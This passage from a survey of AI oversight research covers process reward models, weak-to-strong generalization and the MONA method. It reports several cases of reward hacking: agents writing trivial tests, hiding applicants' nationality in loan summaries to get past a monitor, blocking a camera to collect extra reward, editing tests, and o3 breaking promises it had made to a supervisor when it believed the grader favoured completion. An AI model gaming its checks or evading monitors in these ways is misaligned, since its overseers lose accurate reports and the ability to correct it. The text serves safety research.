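*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, which is when the outcome reward provides no training signal. Before training, a learner with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 46% of problems in the MATH training set, and one with 7 billion did so on 42%. VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in that attempt, then compares this total with the average total across all the attempts. Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The totals are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, with an average of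 0.73. Training therefore encourages the second step of the first attempt, whose total is 0.9, and discourages the second step of the other, whose total is 0.3.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader only to find the first mistake in a failed attempt. The researchers found that 88% of failed attempts begin with at least one correct step, which an outcome reward would penalise along with the rest. They gave this correct beginning a reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct solution. At first, learners exploited the reward by splitting their work into many small steps, so that more of it came before the mistake. The researchers largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct beginning.

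The table gives each learner's average score on mathematics tests. Agrawal and colleagues replace the outcome reward with "Direct" step scores, while Liu, Yu and colleagues blend the two. The two papers use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Learner (billions of parameters) | Outcome reward alone | Direct step scores | Limited step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 24.8 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
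| Qwen2.5 (7) | 42.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3 base (4) | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 base (8) | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned (4) | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Every learner got worse when trained on direct step scores and better when those scores were limited. The smallest learner lost the most by far, nearly 15 points, which is the opposite of what an expertise reversal would predict. In these experiments, whether the grader helped or harmed depended on how the training used it, and the learner's level had no consistent effect.

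Reward hacking accounts for at least some of the harm. On hard problems, Agrawal and colleagues' grader gave an average score of 0.51 to solutions from a learner trained directly on its scores, although fewer than 2% of those solutions were correct. A second grader, not used in training, gave the same solutions an average of 0.03. For solutions from a learner trained with the limited method, the two graders' averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

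The gains in the last column are modest, from 1.4 to 3.0 points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but those figures average the relative changes on each test, which makes small gains on low scores look large. More than two-thirds of the smallest learner's gain came from one competition, the AMC. All the learners have 8 billion parameters or fewer and had probably not overtaken the grader. Both papers mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the grader, which scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, while a later version of the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter learner scores 63.8 without training as a judge. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about learners that judge steps better than their grader.

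Rewarding each step directly can work when the steps are graded accurately. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. The model scored 63.7% on the test, compared with 53.8% when trained with outcome rewards, but its reasoning became long and repetitive. In a sample of 45 problems, its reasoning was free of contradictions and unsupported jumps only 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained on outcomes.

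### Learning to judge steps from verdicts alone

Uesato and colleagues' model learned to judge steps by accident, and Fan and colleagues have since turned this into a deliberate method. They show a model a problem and a solution, and ask it to think the solution through, label every step, and then say whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on whether this final verdict is right, but training still encourages careful checking of steps because it tends to produce better verdicts.

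Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than R1 and every trained grader that Fan and colleagues tested, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 87.9. Written reasoning is essential. A related 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling, but 0.7 when it labelled straight away.

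Fan and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps. In bits of information, it is at least

H − E − U,

where H is how uncertain the overall verdict is before the model reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its remaining error rate, and U is how uncertain the verdict would still be if the correctness of every step were known. If a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, H is 1 bit. If the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, E is 0.47 bits. In mathematics U is small, since a solution with no wrong steps almost always has the right answer. If it is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

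When step quality and success are less closely linked, U is larger and the guarantee weakens. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, without taking a clearly wrong step. On a benchmark of agents' work, the method raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The method can also fail in mathematics. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its overall verdicts kept improving, but its step labels improved and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for detecting that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

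This method trains a judge and leaves the solver unchanged. Together with Feng and colleagues' results, though, it suggests that developers can improve step judging along with problem solving, without step labels from a better teacher. That removes one reason to expect a ceiling on performance. It is less reassuring for safety, because a model that grades its own steps may miss the same kinds of errors it makes, as QwQ did when it approved its own wrong solutions. Graders trained on easy problems and used on hard ones raise a related difficulty.

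### Proof checkers

Some graders of mathematical steps stay accurate however far the learner surpasses them. In a formal language such as Lean, people or models write definitions and proofs as code, and a program accepts an inference only if it follows from fixed rules. The program applies the same rules to a beginner's exercise and to a proof too long for anyone to read. The Lean checker could not have found Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it could verify every step. Because the checker accepts a proof only when every step passes, process and outcome supervision coincide, and the mask solution with "2 days in a day" could never get full marks.

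A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that a formal statement matches the one people meant. For example, the invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. It asks whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of that space, such as a line or a plane through the origin, into itself. If someone translated the problem into Lean but forgot to require infinitely many dimensions and complex numbers, rotating a flat plane by 90 degrees would be a counterexample, because every line through the origin moves to a different line. Lean would accept the proof, which would be correct but would establish only a trivial fact.

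Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work than checking the proof, and less than a human judge has to do for a long informal proof, but it requires understanding the mathematics. Reading the statement matters most when the learner also writes it, because if training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, the learner can earn the reward by stating and proving something easier than the problem it was given.

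## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A proof checker stays accurate however capable the learner becomes, but most supervisors make mistakes, and a learner trained on their answers might copy those mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model as the learner. The learner usually outperformed its supervisor, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

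### The share of the gap a learner recovers

Burns and colleagues trained the small model on correct answers to part of a dataset and had it answer the rest. They then trained the large model on these answers, or labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success, performance gap recovered, is

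(learner's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, which put 56.6% of photographs in the right category. A stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

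of the gap. A learner that only matched its teacher would recover 0%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger learner and the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often more than 50% with the largest learners | Rises |
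| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The poor result on chatbot replies matters most for oversight, because companies use models trained on this task to reward chatbots during training. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

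Several remedies partly worked. In chess, the teacher trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the teacher's labels, but the same method helped little on the language questions and not at all on chatbot replies. On the language questions, training the learner partly toward its own confident answers, even where the labels differed, raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest learner. It slightly hurt smaller learners.

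### What the learner gains from the labels

Performance gap recovered compares the learner with its teacher, so it can be high even if the learner gained almost nothing from the labels. Measuring the benefit of the labels also requires the learner's score without them, which *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports for five sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Trusted labels are those that a filter picked as likely to be right.

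| Teacher and its score | Learner (billions of parameters) | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 43.1 | 7 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2, 43.1 | 13 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 52.6 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3, 52.6 | 4 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3, 52.6 | 8 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
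| Qwen3, 52.6 | 14 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Every learner was at least 16 points ahead of its teacher before training, and every one improved, even with randomly chosen labels. Random labels added about 6.5 points for each of the three largest Qwen learners, even as the learner's lead over the teacher grew from 19 to 27 points, which counts against a reversal. The OLMo2 results are less favourable, since random labels added 4.2 points for the smaller learner and only 0.9 for the larger one.

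The larger OLMo2 learner also shows how performance gap recovered can mislead. With random labels, the learner recovered (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 83%, of the gap. But it was already 30.7 points ahead of its teacher before training, and training extended that lead only to 31.6. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the learner's untrained score in place of the teacher's, which gives a recovery of 12%.

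Some of the benefit may come from learning how to respond rather than what is true, since a weak teacher can show a strong model what the task is. These learners had been pretrained on text but not trained further to be assistants. On chess puzzles, learners of the same kind scored zero before fine-tuning, probably because they didn't answer in the expected way.

### When a learner copies the mistakes

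Burns and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a strong model often already has the right concept. Suppose a teacher marks statements as true or false and gets 30% of them wrong. If its mistakes are scattered, no simple rule predicts them, and the rule that best fits the labels is still "mark the true statements as true". A learner that already distinguishes true statements from false ones can learn this rule and label statements more accurately than its teacher did.

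In an experiment with simple classifiers, the learner did much better than its labels when the teacher's mistakes were random, but barely improved on the teacher when it could reproduce all of the teacher's judgements. Another experiment made copying trivial for language models by adding the teacher's verdict to each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the method that favours the learner's own confident answers.

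In the ordinary experiments, learners copied only some of their teachers' mistakes, and larger learners copied fewer. Too much training made the copying worse. On chatbot replies, the accuracy of learners far ahead of their teacher often rose at first and then fell before they had seen every label once, so even new labels from a weak teacher can eventually hurt a strong learner. Learners only slightly ahead usually kept improving. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered on chatbot replies and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point requires correct labels.

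Burns and colleagues expect that a learner with unlimited weak labels would eventually imitate its teacher perfectly. They trained their models on a limited set of labels, usually one per question. The agents that Huang and colleagues trained with a permanent teacher received a score for every token over 150 rounds, which may be why they finished near the teacher's level.

### Deciding which labels to use

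If the harm comes from wrong labels, removing them should help. A trust function estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small neural network for this, which takes as input the teacher's internal activity at the end of its answer. They trained it on other questions with known answers, then kept only the labels with the highest estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels they kept from the Qwen teacher were right, though that teacher scores only 52.6% on the tests. Keeping the labels the teacher gave the highest probability was little better than choosing at random.

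The filter, which the researchers had trained on easier mathematics problems, also worked when the teacher was very weak. On AIME competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 4.3%, and a 4-billion-parameter learner scored 10.9% before training. After reinforcement learning, the learner scored 19.6% with randomly chosen weak labels, 22.0% with those the filter selected, and 22.9% with correct labels.

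In chess, training on a weak teacher's filtered labels sometimes works better than training on correct ones. A Qwen teacher that solved 6.9% of puzzles supplied moves to a 14-billion-parameter learner, which then solved 44.1%. When trained on the same number of correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, the learner solved 39.9%. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the listed solutions, the learner still solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A chain of learners, each teaching the next, reached 48.2%. But a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 learner solved 41.5% with filtered labels, compared with 54.5% with correct ones.

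In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) look at the learner's reliability instead of the teacher's. They train the learner to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 80%, they train the learner on its own answer. Otherwise, they adjust the teacher's label toward the labels of similar questions and train the learner on the result.

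The teacher in their harder test was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the learner was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, GPT-2 scored 64.7%. The learner scored 77.9% with ordinary training on GPT-2's labels, 83.3% with the selective method and 93.4% with correct labels. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the teacher scored 64.9%, and the learner scored 65.9%, 68.6% and 89.9% with the same three kinds of training. With three other methods, the learner scored below its teacher on the passage questions, at 61.0% to 62.8%. One of these was the confidence method that had worked so well for Burns and colleagues, so encouraging a learner to trust itself apparently can reinforce its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

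Selection may account for only part of the improvement. The selective method uses extra science questions with correct answers to train the learner's estimate of what it knows. With a better teacher, it beat ordinary training by about 2.5 points on each of three tests. But when Lang and colleagues added those extra questions as a side task, without using them to select labels, the learner still gained 0.9 to 1.9 points.

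The estimates also became unreliable on unfamiliar work. After training on one set of science questions, the model ranked a question it could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time in another set. On grade-school mathematics problems the figure was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A learner that relied on such estimates would discard some of the teacher's good labels and keep its own bad ones.

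### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

The most accurate supervisor does not always produce the most accurate learner. Suppose house prices rise in a straight line with size, and the learner can fit only a straight line. An erratic teacher's prices are alternately 10 too high and 10 too low from one house to the next, while a biased teacher's prices are always 5 too high. The biased teacher is more accurate, but its learner also prices every house 5 too high. The erratic teacher's errors almost cancel out when the learner fits its line, so its learner ends up close to the true prices.

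*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for a family of simple learners whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. A teacher's usefulness depends on how much of its error remains after the learner has filtered it. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the learner's squared error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. In simulations, the correlation between ranking teachers by accuracy and ranking them by usefulness to the learner was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no particular pattern and 0.34 when they did.

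Unlabelled data can't settle which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but getting the best learner requires opposite choices about which teacher to rely on more. Comparing the teachers doesn't help, because it can't reveal an error they all share. Some correct labels are necessary, though a modest number can be enough.

Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy misleads this much in practice. Burns and colleagues had already found something similar with language models rather than simple linear learners, though their label mistakes were also artificial. They made several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different mistakes, for instance by flipping labels at random or flipping those on the longest questions. Learners trained on these sets recovered very different shares of the gap.

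### Step labels from easy problems and noisy judges

When people don't understand a task well enough to label it, they can also label only easier tasks and hope that the trained model will succeed on the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. When Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than without the training.

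Graders may carry over to harder problems better than demonstrations do. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained step graders on the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them on the two harder levels. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the grader's score. This weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A grader with 7 billion parameters also improved the answers of a model with 34 billion.

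The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with one of these graders solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But nearly all its improvement was on easy problems. On the hard ones, its score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of 262. Another training method reached the same 16.0% using only easy problems, and fell to 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added hard problems that only the grader could score.

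Good step labels are harder to get outside mathematics, at any level. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a step grader for questions such as whether switching off one gene in a type of human cell changes the activity of another. They collected several automatic verdicts on each step instead of paying biologists. Some verdicts came from a large model acting as judge, and others from smaller models that tried to finish the solution. They then looked for steps on which the verdicts agreed, and for steps where the verdicts also agreed on other steps with similar meanings.

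Training the grader on 100,000 solutions chosen with these signals worked about as well as training it on all 351,000. On a cell type the grader had not seen, using it to pick the best of eight solutions scored about 64.5 when it was trained on the chosen solutions and 64.0 when it was trained on all of them, compared with 55.6 for majority voting. The score combines how many of the real effects the answers identify with how many of the effects they report are real.

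These noisy labels don't closely resemble supervision from a weaker teacher, because the judge had 32 billion parameters, eight times as many as the grader, and saw the correct final answer. Chan and colleagues also measured success by final answers, so their results don't show whether biologists would agree with the grader about the steps.

### Human labels and the model's own judgements

If a strong model already has the right concepts, it may not need a teacher's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label examples without seeing any correct answers. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy for the model to predict from the others and no labels contradict each other, as they would if they rated reply A better than B and B better than A. The model then trains on those labels.

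In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, a model trained on human labels was right 65.5% of the time and one trained on its own labels 68.0%. Each human training label came from one person, while the test's answer key was a majority vote of four people. The individual labels were probably noisier than the key, and the model's consistent labels came closer to the consensus, so the difference doesn't mean that the model understood helpfulness better than people do.

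The human labels did much worse on a task that people find hard. Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of blog posts and asked which post a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on the test questions and 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, on the examples meant to guide the model. The model scored about 80% using its own labels, the same as with correct ones. The people's labels were too inaccurate to bring out what the model could already do.

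Wen and colleagues also used each kind of label to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on general chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Another Anthropic model scored the assistants, so these results also depend on how reliable its scores are.

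The method can't discover a human preference that isn't already a natural idea to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model did no better than chance at labelling which poems that person would prefer. People still have to say what they value, even when they are poor at labelling examples of it. Wen and colleagues also expect people to check the model's interpretation.

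### Mistakes that nobody can see

The main objection to all this work is that the researchers had correct labels to score against. They needed these labels to calculate how much of the gap a learner had recovered. Burns and colleagues also checked against them many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. Someone supervising superhuman work would have no correct labels, and couldn't easily tell whether a learner had gone beyond the labels it was trained on or started to copy their mistakes.

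Burns and colleagues also warn that their learners' task may have been too easy, because the text they learned from probably contained good human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its learners had never seen labelled images. A greater worry is that large models, which train on vast amounts of human writing, may become very good at predicting human mistakes, even though they seem to have difficulty imitating small models' mistakes.

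Suppose reviewers label computer code as safe or unsafe, and always miss one subtle kind of security flaw. A strong learner could learn to recognise either safe code or code that the reviewers would call safe. The labels always match the reviewers' opinion but only usually match the truth, so enough training would favour learning the opinion. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help. If the flaw is rare, the learner could recover nearly all of the measured gap and still approve every program that contains it.

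## Rewarding each action by an overseer's approval

In the cases so far, a teacher holding a learner back was only a drawback. But people who supervise a system's steps to keep it safe may deliberately accept worse performance, because they don't trust how the system might get better results.

### Judging a plan before anyone sees the result

In its 2022 essay, Ought argues for supervising AI the way engineers judged the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

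Suppose a company trains an AI adviser by rewarding it for business returns. If misleading investors raises returns, training reinforces it, whether or not anybody notices. The company could instead reward the adviser for proposals that a supervisor approves in advance. Training would then reinforce misleading investors only if the supervisor approved a proposal to do so.

Ought also points out that some results arrive too late to train on. A forecast about a vaccine may take thirty years to confirm, but people can check the reasoning behind it today.

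Scoring each step isn't enough if the learner is still rewarded for the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that process supervision often scores every step and then trains the learner to maximise the total. The learner can still gain from a step that looks harmless now but increases its reward later. They call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps to work.

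### What MONA maximises

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The learner is short-sighted and the overseer looks ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards expected for the next two steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA instead maximises

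r₀ + A,

where A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing how things turn out.

Camera Dropbox, one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, illustrates the difference. An agent on a small grid with two boxes has to push one into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

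Suppose the honest job takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15, and later rewards count in full. With ordinary training, starting the honest job is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and starting the trick is worth 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. With MONA, a move is worth its own reward plus the overseer's forecast of the score for finishing the job as intended. A move toward the hole leaves four moves, for a total of −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move toward the camera leaves six, because the agent has to come back, for a total of −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93.

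| First move | Value in ordinary training | Value in MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the hole | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Toward the camera | 1.85 | 0.93 |

The overseer doesn't need to know that the trick exists. It only has to see no point in moving toward the camera.

This also distinguishes MONA from training against a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, until a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward, because it doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

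### Three tasks that reward cheating

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which cheating takes more than one step. They used the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA, and changed only whether rewards for later steps could influence earlier steps.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA | Measured reward that MONA gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and programs that did little more than pass them | Useful tests and better programs | Some, but its programs did better on separate tests |
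| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hid the applicant's nationality in the summary and used it | Ignored nationality | About 0.6 (0.4 instead of nearly 1) |
| Push one box into the hole | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box | The reward for the second box |

In the programming task, the agent wrote its own tests and earned its main reward when its program passed them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. One problem was to sort a list. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function.

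In the loan task, the researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and an applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent almost never triggered it, but still got a nearly perfect score by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. It described a Welsh teacher with little money left after expenses as having a stable job, but suggested checking the employment history of an otherwise identical English teacher. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

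The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it, probably because the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before this training. In other settings, however, rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks acceptable can make that reasoning less informative.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents on the box task. Ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In a separate experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

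These tests show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat, but they provide little evidence about how much it reduces useful performance. The researchers designed all three tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating, and giving it up lost nothing that anyone wanted. Measuring that reduction would require a task in which the overseer fails to appreciate the best plan.

### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

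The standard example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its Go match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit such a move when it leads to a win. With MONA, an overseer who thought it was a blunder would give it a low score, and training would discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

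This limit is looser than the one on a learner that always copies a teacher's moves, because the overseer only has to recognise a good move. Suppose an expert wins 60% of the time after their usual move but would win 70% of the time after a different one. If the overseer's forecasts reflect this, MONA chooses the better move, even if the expert would never have thought of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on such forecasts does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the forecasts assume the best possible play from then on. Both proofs require accurate forecasts and perfect training. The learner can therefore play better than the overseer, but only through moves whose value the overseer can foresee.

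The researchers accept this limit because most tasks don't have a score as reliable as the one in Go. When the score is flawed, people may be unable to tell whether a strange plan that earns a high reward is brilliant or exploits the flaw. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much work on scalable oversight tries to widen the beam, while MONA removes the reward for pursuing strategies outside it. They think the limit is probably worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems. For the systems of early 2025, the paper recommended better monitoring instead.

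MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. Flattering a user also takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough that people can judge each one accurately and none can do unacceptable harm. With a very capable system, that could mean very small steps. The safety benefit also depends on the overseer's ability, because an overseer who can't judge even one step gives little protection.

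### The pressure to reward results

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of the idea that predates the MONA paper, predicts that once AI systems are capable enough to transform the world, a team using this kind of supervision will fall far behind one that does whatever makes its AI most powerful. It agrees that the method avoids rewarding an AI for gaining real-world power, but calls the likely loss in performance "super high".

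In the critique's analogy, the AI is like an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent. The employee cares only whether the boss would think sending it was a good idea, not whether the recipient replies or the project succeeds. The boss may also need to know a great deal about the project to judge a single step. According to the critique, the AI will stop proposing steps that depend on such knowledge unless the boss is willing to do nearly as much work as redoing the project.

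Another objection in the critique is that the method may not be safe enough. An AI that thinks for hours before each step needs to understand the future to predict what its overseer will approve. It might come to care about that future, and caring could help it earn approval as long as its aims match the overseer's, in which case training would reinforce those aims instead of removing them. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive for long-term cheating but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it.

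Ought also expects strong pressure to reward results. Training a whole system on one final measure can almost always improve that measure, and in computer vision and language, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Ought hopes people will switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble, provided it works well enough by then.

A higher measured score isn't always a real advantage. In MONA's programming task, a team using ordinary training would have scored higher but written worse programs. The researchers could see this only because they had separate, reliable tests. Without such tests, that team might appear to be winning.

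### Improving the overseer's forecasts

A more far-sighted overseer would reduce the performance lost by using MONA. In a comment on the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one contributor suggests that AI models could debate which of two possible steps is better until a person is convinced. Developers would use the person's choices to train the model that gives approval. The person would prefer several steps they understood to one leap they couldn't follow, even if the leap was correct. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, in which traders bet on how useful an action will be.

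But better predictions can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, traders might notice that the tone of a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it was likely to succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested for a similar danger by basing approval on the results of loan decisions made by a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Approval has to depend on whether the action seems sensible to the overseer, rather than on how it turns out. AI help is therefore safest when it explains a plan to the overseer, and riskier when it only predicts success.

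Forecasts don't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts in the box task, the agent could still do well without cheating if training counted the rewards for a few future moves. If training counted too many, the agent cheated again. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could safely count more future moves, but developers won't usually know how complicated an undiscovered trick is.

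Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the box task with learned ones. One small model estimated how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference was the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect forecasts. Poor learned forecasts may explain the low success rate, but the runs were also very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

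### What training on results can do to a model

Evidence about the alternative comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was increasingly doing what its grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else.

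Those two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences. Both copies then did a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

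| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the program's tests, and then broke its promise. The difference also grew in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to regulators.

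The late version might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues tested whose wishes the model followed when different parties wanted different programming styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Its preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

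The researchers found a similar pattern in two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass programming tests without supervising their steps. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

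The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. The results still support Ought's concern that training on results can teach a system to pursue the measure instead of what people want, but they don't show that approving each step would prevent this. An agent trained with MONA is also rewarded for pleasing whoever scores it, and could learn to seek approval in the same way. MONA's advantage is that it wouldn't reward the agent for using one step to set up a deception that succeeds in a later one.

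## People and weaker models judging stronger systems
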